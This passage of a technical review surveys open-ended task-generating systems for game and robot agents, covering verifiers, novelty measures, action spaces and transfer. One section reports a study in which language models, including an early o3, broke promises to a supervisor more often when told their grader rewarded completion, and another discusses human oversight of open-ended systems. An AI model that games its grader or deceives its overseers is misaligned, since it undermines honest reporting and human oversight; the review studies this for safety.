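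Another approach is to prevent the system from loosening its verifier. CODE-SHARP does this on a small scale by forbidding variants of a skill from changing the skill's success condition. *ENPIRE* (2026) extends automated improvement to physical robots. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), ENPIRE's coding agents can change the training code and how the policy learns, but the robot tasks, safety interfaces and reset conditions limit what they can do. ENPIRE also handles verification and resetting in a separate module.

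Freezing a verifier keeps its standard from slipping, but it also preserves every flaw. A learner can keep searching for the hidden-drawer pose until the verifier changes. A fixed verifier also covers only the tasks that someone anticipated, which suits a robot with a set list of jobs better than a proposer that invents new ones. Some systems compromise by freezing the verifier for part of training and replacing it only with one that does better on examples with known answers.

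Human checks can cover new tasks, and even a small number can be useful. If people label 100 randomly chosen attempts that the judge accepted, they can estimate the judge's precision to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 49% from 95%. They would have to repeat this as the learner changes. But people can't see contact forces either, and they disagree more about how a task was done than about whether it was done. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for task completion and 0.54 for naturalness.

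### When the learner has beliefs about its grader

A small network that hovers at a handle repeats actions that earned points, but it doesn't model the reward program that awarded them. A language model in training could work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model acts just like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

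To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on invented documents that described different graders. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores its grader, the documents about the grader shouldn't make it more willing to break the promise.

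An early version of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run without safety training, broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version from the same run, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a separate model, training that encouraged reward hacking raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

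Training on many generated tasks might encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick that suits one task helps only there. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a mathematical toy model, enough variety in the training environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. This result is only a hypothesis about real training.

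These studies have little bearing on a learner like CODE-SHARP's, whose network receives a view of the game and an encoded goal and has no apparent way to represent a grader. It can still exploit a faulty reward, but the remedy is to fix the reward. The findings are more relevant to SIMA 2, Absolute Zero and PEAR, in which the learner is a foundation model that may know a lot about how people train and grade such models, but the o3 experiments involved coding and honesty tests, not games, robots or tasks that a model had proposed. Researchers could use the same method to test the connection directly, by training copies of a game-playing model on documents that describe different rubrics and checking whether they play differently.

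## Do these systems keep finding tasks worth learning?

A system with accurate rewards can still run out of useful tasks. It may keep rewording old tasks, propose tasks the learner can't master, or stall after using everything the foundation model knows about a world. An open-ended system avoids these problems because its tasks stay new and learnable, but whether a task is new depends on the observer.

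### A definition with an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the observer part of the definition. A system produces a series of *artifacts*, such as tasks, skills or successive versions of an agent. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts artifact $T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The system is *novel* if there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict:

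$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists\, T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the series always makes a given future artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. These invented prediction errors follow the pattern.

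| | Skill 60 | Skill 80 | Skill 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing 20 skills | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| After seeing 40 skills | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The errors rise from left to right, so the skills keep getting more surprising. They also fall from top to bottom, so studying earlier skills helps the observer predict later ones. Television static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned that every pixel is random, no later frame is harder to predict than the last. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

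The answer can change with the observer. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien who has mastered aerospace finds nothing new. The definition has no separate term for how interesting an artifact is, because the observer's choice of error measure already determines which features matter. The observer has to choose that measure without knowing the system, because otherwise almost anything could meet the definition.

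To show that an archive of skills is open-ended, researchers would therefore have to choose an observer and an error measure in advance, fit a predictor to the early skills, and check both conditions on the later ones. A finite run could show open-endedness only for the period it covers. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent trained in a 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limited task variety and network size.

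### CODE-SHARP's longest run

Bornemann and colleagues ran their longest test of CODE-SHARP in the full version of Craftax, which they call Craftax-Extended. Each of three runs had 100 rounds of proposals and two billion steps of practice, four times the rounds and 20 times the steps of their Craftax-Classic experiment. The archives reached about 90 skills on average.

The team then tested the agents on four long tasks, each with 5 to 11 milestones in a fixed order. The score is a form of geometric mean of the milestone success rates, which gives extra weight to improvements on milestones the agents rarely reach. The table compares CODE-SHARP with an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then fine-tuned. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

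| Task | Last milestone | CODE-SHARP | Game rewards, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting | Make iron armour | 66.5 (48.2–80.0) | 58.1 (56.3–60.0) |
| Dungeon | Return to the surface and eat | 87.4 (81.1–93.0) | 77.1 (74.9–79.5) |
| Mines | Find a diamond on the third level | 35.6 (31.2–40.7) | 39.2 (36.6–41.7) |
| Navigation | Find an enchantment table on the fourth level | 12.7 (10.5–15.1) | 17.3 (15.8–18.8) |
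| Average | | 50.5 | 47.9 |

The averages are close, although CODE-SHARP's agent had no training on these tasks. It did better on the two tasks nearest the surface and worse on the two that go deeper. In the Navigation task, it reached the fourth level, the Sewers, in 0.9% of attempts, compared with 5.6% for the other agent.

Some of the conditions helped CODE-SHARP. The run protected the agent's health level, which helps considerably in Craftax's deadly dungeons, and the proposer again drew on a hand-written list of skill categories. At test time, a foundation model read the milestones, the source code and the archive, then wrote a plan that assigned a skill to each milestone. Its plan for the Navigation task had the agent drink, eat and make a stone sword before going underground.

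An agent trained only on the game's rewards can't follow such a plan, and it averaged 21.6 without fine-tuning. But planning alone doesn't explain CODE-SHARP's score, since the average was 14.1 with flat programs in place of the nested ones.

### Were the last skills still new?

Bornemann and colleagues say they stopped at 100 rounds because of limited computing resources, not because discovery had stalled. They also tested plans that could use only the skills found by a given round. Scores kept rising as more skills became available, first on tasks near the surface and later on deeper ones.

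The team published the full archive from one run, apparently in order of discovery. The last entry is going down to the Sewers, so the system was still reaching new places, and it had five of the game's nine levels left to explore.

However, the later skills add less. Of the 58 skills in the archive up to the agent's first arrival in the Gnomish Mines, the third level, 4 have the same success condition as an earlier skill, compared with 9 of the 38 skills after that. For example, three skills succeed when the agent is near water in the Mines and differ only in how it gets there. A new route to the same outcome can be useful if the old route is unreliable, but it doesn't extend what the agent can achieve.

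The team's audit would not detect this kind of repetition because it treats two skills as different if their prerequisites differ. It found no exact duplicates in Craftax-Classic, but Bornemann and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is weak at spotting near-duplicates. The audit also found that 9.6% of the accepted skills in Craftax-Classic had a faulty success condition, which counted a monster as killed if it had merely disappeared outside the agent's view.

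As further evidence of growth, the team reports that the average complexity of the archive rose steadily. It defines the complexity of a skill $\sigma$ with prerequisites $u_i$ as

$$C(\sigma) = 1 + \sum_i C(u_i).$$

Finding a tree has a complexity of 1, mining wood 2, and making a stone pickaxe 14. But turning to face the upward ladder in the Gnomish Mines has a complexity of 23, because the formula adds up everything the agent had to do to get there. The measure therefore rises whenever the agent goes deeper, even if the only new behaviour is turning to face a ladder. The benchmark scores are better evidence because learning such a simple behaviour can't raise them.

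### Interest or measured progress?

Some researchers want a foundation model to decide which tasks are interesting, and others want to measure which tasks the learner is improving at. OMNI does both and reports that the combination worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

To test the value of a sense of interest in OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues made a version that no longer asked the proposer for interesting tasks and skipped the later interest check. They call this version "Learning Progress Only", although it doesn't calculate learning progress. It still shows the proposer which tasks the robot has learned and which it has failed. A second version kept the interest model but removed the archive.

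The team first compared the variety of the tasks. They used a text encoder to turn each task's description and code into a vector, projected the vectors onto a plane, divided the plane into a grid and counted the occupied cells. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version, but the team ran each version only three times. With samples that small, every run of the full system would beat every run of a reduced version by chance 1 time in 20, so the reported significance level of $p < 0.05$ is borderline. The robot did no training in these runs, so they measure the variety of the proposed tasks, not of what a learner could do.

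The second comparison did include training, with five runs per version. It counted tasks that were suitably difficult, that the robot solved, and that a foundation model judged interesting compared with those already solved. The full system again came first, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. But the full system also selects tasks that a model judges interesting, so this measure favors it. The count also depends on OMNI-EPIC's own success checks, which agreed with people's judgments 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

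Measuring learning progress over many goals takes a lot of attempts. At 5,000 attempts per estimate, one pass over 10,000 goals takes 50 million, and the estimates go out of date as the learner improves. *MAGELLAN* (2025) instead predicts the progress of a language model agent, using the agent's own language model to learn how goals relate in meaning. Results on one goal then inform the estimates for similar goals. For instance, progress at picking up a red key could raise the predicted progress for a blue key before the agent has tried it. Earlier methods either scaled badly or relied on experts to sort the goals into categories.

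With these predictions guiding its practice, the agent mastered every goal in a large set. This weakens the objection that learning progress is impractical to track when there are many goals. The predictions may also reduce the problem of near-copies, such as ten versions of the same pickaxe task. If practice on one version teaches the agent the other nine, the predictor can lower its estimates of learning progress for all ten at once. Until then, the copies would still take up practice time. *MAGELLAN* also chooses only among goals it is given, so an agent that masters them all has nothing more to learn. The paper suggests applying the method to goals written as code, which a language model could keep adding to.

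In CODE-SHARP's 2026 ablation, drawing the next skill to practise at random, instead of favouring rare opportunities, lowered the benchmark score by more than a third. The score fell to 13.5 when the team also removed the reward scaling and ended each episode after one skill. Choosing what to practise clearly matters once the tasks exist. But because every agent trained on the same finished archive, the ablation doesn't test which tasks a system should add to its archive, which is what the two camps disagree about.

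A direct test would have the same proposer supply tasks to four systems: one with an interest check, one with measured progress, one with both and one with neither. People would write the final test tasks in advance, so that the result would not depend on a model's judgment of which tasks are interesting.

### Valid, learnable and relevant

In a November 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues compare 19 systems that generate tasks, mostly for robots, on three tests that suggest what a system should check before it keeps a task.

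| Test | What it asks | Systems that check it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Can the system build the scene, can the robot reach the goal, and does the success check measure it? | 15 fully, 4 partly |
| Learnable | Can the current policy learn it? | 8 fully, 1 partly |
| Relevant | Does it help build the ability the designers want? | 1 partly |

A system can check much of a task's validity before training, but it needs the learner's results over repeated attempts to check the other two.

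Two skills from CODE-SHARP's archive show why relevance is the hardest to check. Both have the agent stand beside a ladder in the Gnomish Mines and turn to face it, one at the downward ladder and the other at the upward ladder. Both are valid and easy to learn. The downward-ladder skill became a prerequisite for stepping onto the ladder and then for reaching the Sewers, but no later skill uses the upward-ladder one. It would have been hard to predict this difference when the model proposed them.

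WEDGE, the only system with partial credit, builds new environments around the current policy's failures and keeps those that are hard but still solvable. Each task therefore targets a known weakness, though fixing that weakness may not improve the ability people care about. The survey's standard is strict, because a system gets no credit if its prompt merely asks for relevant tasks or if people assess them afterwards. The gap still matters for systems that revise tasks after a failure. EmbodiedSmith, for example, keeps the success criteria fixed but can change the scene, which may make the task easier.

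Researchers can measure relevance by training one learner with a batch of generated tasks and another without it, then comparing them on tasks that neither has practised. Doing this for every task would take a lot of compute, but it is feasible for large batches. GenSim made a similar comparison for a whole set of tasks and found that, after adaptation to real data, a policy pretrained on the generated tasks did better than one pretrained on the original benchmark tasks. CODE-SHARP's rising benchmark scores are similar evidence, because they show that the archive as a whole became more useful for tasks that people had chosen.

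A system such as OMNI-EPIC has no fixed target, so somebody has to decide what the robot should be good at before relevance can be measured.

### Keeping people in charge of the direction

People can influence self-set tasks by writing rules for the model that proposes them. Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024) did this with a fleet of physical robots. A foundation model suggested tasks based on what each robot could see, and its prompt included a "robot constitution". The rules drew on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and excluded tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Despite these rules, the recorded attempts were more diverse than earlier datasets designed by hand, according to Dong and colleagues.

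Rules of this kind exclude hazards that somebody has thought of. They are less useful against a series of tasks that each look harmless but together cause harm, such as filling a cup with water and later putting the cup on a laptop. CODE-SHARP's hand-written categories instead list what the proposer may suggest. This is safer, but it also stops the system from discovering kinds of skill that its designers didn't foresee.

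Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman wrote in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-Ended AI* (2020) that people want open-ended systems because they produce things nobody expected, but that this also makes them hard to predict and control. Clune later helped build OMNI and OMNI-EPIC. Sheth and colleagues argued in 2025 that the risks grow because such systems keep changing and build on their own output. A safety check on today's system may therefore be of little use in predicting what it will do after another thousand rounds.

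One reply is that the environment limits what can go wrong. Nachkov and colleagues point out that no system is fully open-ended, because its architecture, objectives and environment all constrain it. CODE-SHARP's agent can issue only Craftax's 43 commands, so even a badly chosen task stays inside the game. This argument is good for a simulator but weak for a physical robot or an agent with internet access.

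Hughes and colleagues argue instead that people will need new solutions to manage the risks of advanced AI, and that open-ended systems can help find them if people steer the search towards knowledge humans can understand. But they caution that a system with a better memory than ours might keep learning from its own discoveries long after people could no longer follow them. They conclude that, for safety, human observers must come first. Designers could pause a system when people who have studied its earlier output no longer understand the new output any better than people who haven't.

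A user's directions also need to have a lasting effect. In experiments by Nachkov and colleagues, a user could tell the agent to choose more novel tasks, and its next choice reflected this. But the effect soon disappeared because the agent didn't save the feedback. A system meant to follow people's directions for thousands of rounds should store them where the agent can't lose or overwrite them.

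### Growth or a list the model already knew

A foundation model may know so many tasks that listing them looks like discovering new ones. Hughes and colleagues describe a reader who works through Wikipedia in a well-chosen order. Although every article existed before the reader started, the series seems open-ended until the reader's memory is full, because the articles keep surprising the reader and earlier ones help with later ones.

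Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that OMNI-EPIC may be producing environments similar to some in its models' training data. They searched online and found no copies, and they argue that familiar environments would still be useful for training. But the environments could still be simple recombinations of familiar tasks. The same doubt applies to CODE-SHARP, which used Minecraft recipes when it didn't have the game's source code.

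An experiment could separate the two explanations. It would use a newly generated crafting game with random recipes and invented object names, so that no model could know the rules from its training. The proposer would see the game's state variables but not its source code, because the code would amount to another list. People who know the rules would write a hidden set of test tasks. Three systems would then use the same foundation model, the same kind of learner, and equal budgets for proposals and practice:

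1. **Fixed list.** The model writes all its tasks before the learner starts.
2. **Real feedback.** The model proposes tasks in rounds and sees what the learner did in each one.
3. **False feedback.** The model also works in rounds, but the records come from a learner in a different generated game.

The third system is needed because a model that works in rounds might write better tasks just from having more chances to reason. To tell whether two systems had proposed the same task, researchers would run both success checks on the same recorded game states and see whether the results match. Tasks that differ only in wording would then not count as new.

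If the model is only drawing on its existing knowledge, most of the later tasks from the system with real feedback should also appear on the fixed list, and the two learners should level off at about the same point on the hidden tests. If the system is growing, fewer and fewer of its later tasks should appear on that list, and its learner should pass hidden tests that the other two never pass. Doubling the number of rounds would show whether its lead keeps widening. If the lead stops widening, the round at which that happens is an estimate of how long the system stays open-ended.

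## What has to be rebuilt for a new action space

An agent with the wrong commands may have no hope of learning a task, even if the task is sensible and the reward is accurate. In the version of Crafter used in ELLM, for example, an agent next to a tree needs only one command, "chop tree", to get a piece of wood. *LogicGuard* (2025), in which a language model plays Minecraft, provides a function called `mineBlock` that fetches a block from up to 32 blocks away and leaves the walking to route-planning software.

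Other agents play Minecraft through MineRL, a research version with simulated keys and mouse movements. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), half an hour of MineRL play is 36,000 steps, or 20 commands per second. The goal of getting wood hasn't changed, but the learner has to turn, walk, aim and hold down the attack button itself.

### The proposer's idea of an easy step

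A proposer's guesses about what a learner can do come from text about people and familiar games. People treat "walk to the tree" as one instruction, but it takes a few moves in Crafter and may take thousands of torque commands on a legged robot.

CODE-SHARP's prompts contain a similar assumption. Bornemann and colleagues tell the proposer to assume that the agent can learn basic actions, such as moving forwards or putting down an object, by itself. They also tell the judge to accept a skill even if its prerequisite leaves the agent a few steps short of the target. Both instructions make sense in Craftax, where moving is one of the commands, but for a robot controlled by torques, moving forwards may be the hardest skill to learn.

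A judge that closely follows the rule against single-action skills, which covers one-cell moves, might then reject "take one step forward", which the robot needs to learn first. Changing the prompt would take minutes, but somebody would have to notice the problem.

### Goals that never produce a reward

A simple calculation shows how much the number of commands matters. Suppose an untrained agent picks at random from ten equally likely actions. If one particular action reaches the goal, the agent succeeds once in 10 tries on average. If the goal takes five exact actions in a row, its chance of success per try is

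$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

After 10,000 tries, the agent would have only about a 10% chance of having received the reward even once. CODE-SHARP would then probably record a good proposal as a failed one.

Most tasks are easier than this because many sequences can work. If 50 of the five-action sequences reached the goal, the chance would be 1 in 2,000. But finer commands also make the sequences longer, which can easily lower the chance of success more than the extra working sequences raise it. If breaking a block takes three seconds, an agent in MineRL has to hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would do this about once in $10^{18}$ attempts.

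Researchers sometimes change the game world to make up for difficult controls. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction* tested its planning method in Minecraft with both MineRL's controls and ready-made functions. It had to adjust how often resource items appear in MineRL, but not with the ready-made functions, which were good enough at gathering. Success rates from the two setups therefore aren't directly comparable.

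### Matching events to goals

ELLM can caption actions easily in Crafter because the command "chop tree" and the event "chop tree" happen in the same step. With keys and a mouse, one chop lasts dozens of steps, and an engineer has to decide which step should trigger the caption. OMNI relies on similar code, and Bornemann and colleagues note that writing it takes expert knowledge of the environment's actions, objects and rules.

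CODE-SHARP needs no captioner, but the length of a step still matters. Each success check compares the current state with the previous one, which works well when the wood in an inventory goes from 0 to 1. But a drawer that a robot is pulling may move less than a millimetre between two torque commands, so a check for "more open than before" would reward the robot for rattling it. A fixed threshold, such as 30 centimetres, avoids the problem, but the language model has to write one into the check.

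### Rewards that depend on the commands

Ma and colleagues describe a reward as a function of the environment's state and action variables. Eureka requires only that the source code or another interface expose those variables. Code that checks an outcome can often be reused when the controls change. For example, `agent.inventory.stone_pickaxe >= 1` still works if a game keeps its rules but gets new commands. In a different simulator the variables have different names, but a language model can read the new names and easily rewrite the check.

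Penalties on the agent's actions are harder to reuse. Engineers often add them to discourage wasteful or jerky movement. Suppose a reward subtracts $0.01u^2$ at every step, where $u$ is the number the policy sends to a joint, and the rest of the reward is at most 2 per step.

| Command | Penalty per step | Penalty compared with the rest of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Torque of 50 newton-metres | 25 | 12.5 times as large |
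| Position target of 1 radian | 0.01 | 0.5% as large |

The penalty is so large with torque commands that the robot earns the most reward by going limp. With position targets, it has almost no effect, so it does little to discourage jerky movement.

Multiplying the second penalty by 2,500 would make the numbers equal, but they would still measure different things. Squared torque grows with effort, while a squared position target grows with the joint's distance from its zero angle. An arm motionless at 1 radian would incur the second penalty at every step, while an arm shaking rapidly around zero would incur very little.

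A better reward penalises a physical quantity that the simulator reports, such as the torque that the motors apply. Torque means the same thing whether the policy sets it directly or a position controller computes it. Eureka might also find the bad weight through its summaries of each reward component, but fixing it would take at least one more round, with 16 new training runs.

### The policy and its training settings

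For Crafter, the last layer of the policy network produces 17 probabilities, one for each command. A robot arm with seven joints needs seven continuous numbers, so the network needs a new last layer, which has to learn from scratch. The earlier layers learned to work with the old commands.

A new task can require more training even when the commands stay the same. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a Minecraft agent on 12 tasks, including hunting cows and sheep, and then tested it on hunting pigs. It succeeded in 1.3% of attempts at first and in 46.0% after more training. An agent that started from scratch with the same amount of practice never succeeded. The earlier training helped, but the commands hadn't changed. With new commands, an agent might still recognise a pig but be unable to approach it.

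Training settings also depend on how much each command does. CODE-SHARP uses a discount factor of 0.99. If every old command became 20 finer ones, a reward at the end of the task would be 20 times as many steps away. To give it the same weight as before, the discount factor would have to be

$$\gamma' = 0.99^{1/20} \approx 0.9995.$$

CODE-SHARP also switches to a new target after 200 steps without progress. At 20 commands per second, that is only 10 seconds of play. Keeping the original allowance would require a limit of 4,000 steps.

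Small changes to an interface can have a similar effect. *LoopNav* (2025), a test of models that predict game video, limits a Minecraft bot to turning 0.1 radians per step so that the view changes smoothly. As a result, the bot needs 32 steps to turn around.

Some settings carry over to a new action space. Bornemann and colleagues used the same network and learning settings in Craftax-Classic and XLand-MiniGrid, even though each command accomplishes less in XLand-MiniGrid. They changed the number of proposal rounds and the length of training between rounds. For AI2-THOR, they switched to a different network and different learning settings, which they took from OMNI's experiments. AI2-THOR also uses camera images instead of a grid, so the new commands weren't the only reason for the switch.

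### The engineering behind Minecraft agents

Bornemann and colleagues cite two numbers to show how much earlier systems depended on human work. The first, which is plausible, is the 13,000 lines of JavaScript in Mineflayer, the interface that most language model agents use to play Minecraft. The second, which is misleading, is the 33 years of annotated human gameplay that they say went into training MineDojo's agent.

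#### Mineflayer

PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* documentation describes a high-level interface for creating Minecraft bots. According to *LoopNav*, Mineflayer tracks the blocks around the bot, simulates the bot's movement, and sends the resulting position and viewing direction to the game server. A program can therefore control the bot without looking at the screen or pressing keys.

The line count comes from Bornemann and colleagues. RepositoryStats' *PrismarineJS / mineflayer* page dates the project to January 2011 and lists 2,835 changes over the following 13 years. That history is consistent with a project of that size but doesn't confirm the exact line count.

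Mineflayer is also only part of the software involved. *Voyager* adds ready-made functions such as `mineBlock` on top of it, and *Orak* (2025), a benchmark for language models that play video games, gives its agents the same set. Mineflayer itself took these researchers little work because open-source developers had already written it, but researchers using a less popular game may have to build an equivalent themselves.

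The comparison also overstates CODE-SHARP's independence. LogicGuard's `craftItem` function makes an item if the agent has the ingredients and is near any table it needs. Craftax's command for making a stone pickaxe does the same. CODE-SHARP did not need Mineflayer partly because Crafter's designers had already built similar functions into the action space.

#### MineDojo

For *MineDojo*, Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 YouTube videos with a total length of 33 years. They trained their reward model, MineCLIP, on 640,000 clips of 16 seconds each, which is about 2,840 hours, or roughly 1% of the collection.

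The videos are "annotated" only in the sense that they come with time-aligned transcripts of what the players said. Nobody labelled the actions by hand, and the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. The agent learned to play through reinforcement learning in the game, with MineCLIP's scores as its reward.

MineDojo still took a lot of work that wouldn't help with another game. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023) reports that most of the videos contain material of little use for learning the basics, and that the transcripts don't always match what is on the screen. The paper introduces a cleaner set of 640,000 clips. A game that few people film and narrate wouldn't provide enough material for this approach.

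### How each approach would deal with new commands

Reward code doesn't have to refer to the agent's commands. CODE-SHARP's success checks use only the game's state, so the same archive could in principle train an agent with different commands in the same game. But the archive's success rates would be out of date because they describe what the old learner could do, and some of the rejected skills might be easy with the new commands. Rewarding only outcomes also doesn't help an agent that never reaches them, and it doesn't reward a robot for opening a drawer gently.

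A judge that works from images doesn't need information about the commands either. MineCLIP compares the text of the goal with the agent's latest 16 video frames. Fan and colleagues tested it on eight tasks involving animals and monsters, in which the simulator also gave the agent a bonus for success. With MineCLIP, the average success rate was 37%, compared with 45% for agents trained on hand-written dense rewards. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but eight tasks are too few to show that the two kinds of reward are equally good.

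The judge has to recognise what it sees. When the judge was the standard version of CLIP, which had no training on Minecraft videos, the agent's success rate was 0.0% on all eight tasks. On one of them, fighting a spider, an agent with only the success bonus succeeded 47.8% of the time, so using standard CLIP there was worse than using no judge. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. The timing of the commands can also matter. At 20 frames per second, 16 frames cover only 0.8 seconds, so a slow movement may look like no movement at all.

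Building on earlier skills addresses the exploration problem most directly. In the example with ten actions, an agent that is rewarded for each step and can repeat the steps it has learned needs about 50 tries instead of 100,000. But an untrained agent still has to be able to achieve the first skill. CODE-SHARP's archive starts with finding a tree, which an agent moving randomly in Craftax does fairly often. For a robot controlled by torques, someone would have to name the skills between twitching a joint and walking, and few everyday words exist for them.

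Another option is to keep the commands the same everywhere. SIMA 2 uses a keyboard and mouse in every game, so its designers don't have to write new functions for each one. A shared interface can also provide higher-level functions, as Mineflayer does for Minecraft. But ready-made functions, like the fixed skills that Klissarov and colleagues describe, may rule out the best behaviour and can slow learning if they don't suit the task.

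*OpenKAGE* (2026) tries to avoid these limits by removing `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and similar functions. Its Minecraft agents write their own versions from simpler commands and save the ones that work. They still need a built-in function for waiting, because a waiting loop written by an agent can't move the game's clock forward. A robot would also need a different interface, because Minecraft's commands don't control joints.

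A foundation model that acts directly has the least to relearn because it can read a description of the new commands. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), four copies of a general-purpose coding agent played in a randomly generated world with no human help during the run. Their instructions about the game were a single paragraph telling them to defeat the Ender Dragon.

These agents decided what to do and in what order, but they acted by writing JavaScript for Mineflayer and its route-planning plugin. They received text instead of images and didn't press any keys. The result shows that a current model can play a very long game through a good interface, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do without one. A model that writes code this well might be able to build much of a missing interface itself, at least for a game that lets outside programs read its state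 and send it commands.

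## What happened when systems moved to new worlds and bodies

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different experiments. A team can rerun its whole method in the new setting to produce new rewards and a new policy, keep the old rewards and train only a new policy, or keep the trained policy and test whether it still works. Rerunning the method can show that it is general, but not that the original rewards or policy can be reused.

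### Running the whole method again

Ma and colleagues ran Eureka on ten robot bodies, including a four-legged robot, a two-legged one, a quadcopter, an arm and several hands. Between tasks, they changed only the task description and the environment's code in the prompt. Twenty of the 29 tasks used the same pair of hands. Eureka at least matched the human-written rewards on each of the other nine bodies, but each had only one task.

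On easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, the fixed menu of reward terms from Language to Rewards did about as well as the human-written rewards. It fell far behind them on bodies with many joints, where Eureka's free-form code made the biggest difference.

Eureka reused only its procedure across tasks. Each of the 29 tasks needed its own human-written metric and its own search, for a total of 11,600 training runs. The experiment doesn't show whether a reward found for one body would have worked on another.

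This success may not extend as well to unusual robots. Klissarov and colleagues point out that reward code for simulated robots is available on the internet, so one would expect a language model to be able to write variations on it. Ma and colleagues note that both benchmarks came out around or after the cutoff of GPT-4's training data, so the model had probably not seen these particular rewards. But it could have learned what a typical walking reward looks like, so a body that few people have simulated would be a harder test.

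CODE-SHARP ran in three worlds, scoring highest in Craftax-Classic and lowest in AI2-THOR. The worlds differ in how much one action does, which could explain the scores, but Bornemann and colleagues also report several other differences. The table lists these differences.

| | Craftax-Classic | XLand-MiniGrid | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of one action | Make a stone pickaxe | Turn, or move one cell | Pick up an object |
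| What the model read | Source code | Source code | Initial state of a kitchen |
| Foundation model | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Rounds of proposals | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Steps of practice | 100 million | 100 million | 2.5 million |

How much each action accomplishes doesn't predict the order of the scores. Picking up an object in AI2-THOR accomplishes more than turning in XLand-MiniGrid, yet AI2-THOR has the lowest score. Its agent had a fortieth of the practice and a smaller foundation model, and each world has its own list of achievements, so the scores don't measure the effect of the commands. They do show that the method can work in more than one world. In all three, however, people had already built the commands for walking and picking things up, and the agent never had to control a joint.

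### Keeping the reward and training a new policy

A reward that works in a simulator can fail on the physical version of the same robot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to deal with this. They trained a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to walk at 2 metres per second:

1. Eureka searches for a reward as before, but the prompt also asks for safe, smooth and stable movement. The best reward produces a first policy.
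2. A script changes one physical property of the simulation at a time, such as friction or gravity, and records the range over which that policy still works.
3. GPT-4 reads these ranges, chooses which properties to vary during training, and sets narrower limits where it sees a reason to. For instance, it kept the bounciness of surfaces low because the task wasn't about bouncing. It writes 16 of these settings.
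4. Each setting trains a new policy with the same reward. The team then tests all 16 on the physical robot, because scores from differently randomised simulations aren't comparable.

The robot walked along a five-metre track in the laboratory.

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Fixed | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | Fixed | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Ranges from GPT-4, average policy | 1.66 |
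| DrEureka | Ranges from GPT-4, best policy | 1.83 |
| DrEureka | Ranges from GPT-4, without step 2 | 0.09 |
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 |

The first two rows suggest that the safety instruction made the largest difference. Neither policy trained with varied physics, but the robot couldn't walk with the plain Eureka reward. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting the motors, so a search guided by that score favours rewards without safety terms. The two rows come from different searches, so luck may account for part of the gap. Varying the physics then raised the average speed from 1.21 to 1.66, but only when GPT-4 received the ranges that the first policy could handle. Without those ranges, 15 of the 16 policies were dangerously jerky, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection.

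The human-designed policy had learned to walk at a range of speeds, whereas DrEureka's had a single target speed, so 1.32 is more a reference point than a fair comparison. The team also tested a robot hand that turns a cube for 20 seconds without seeing it. DrEureka's average policy turned the cube 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. But it dropped the cube after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it.

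The team had the Go1 balance on a yoga ball, a task with no human-written reward to compare against. It stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person who stood by to catch it. The simulator couldn't represent a soft, bouncy ball accurately, so the result is a good demonstration of training with varied physics.

DrEureka ran separate searches for the Go1 and the hand rather than moving a reward from one robot to the other. The physical Go1 took the same commands as the simulated one.

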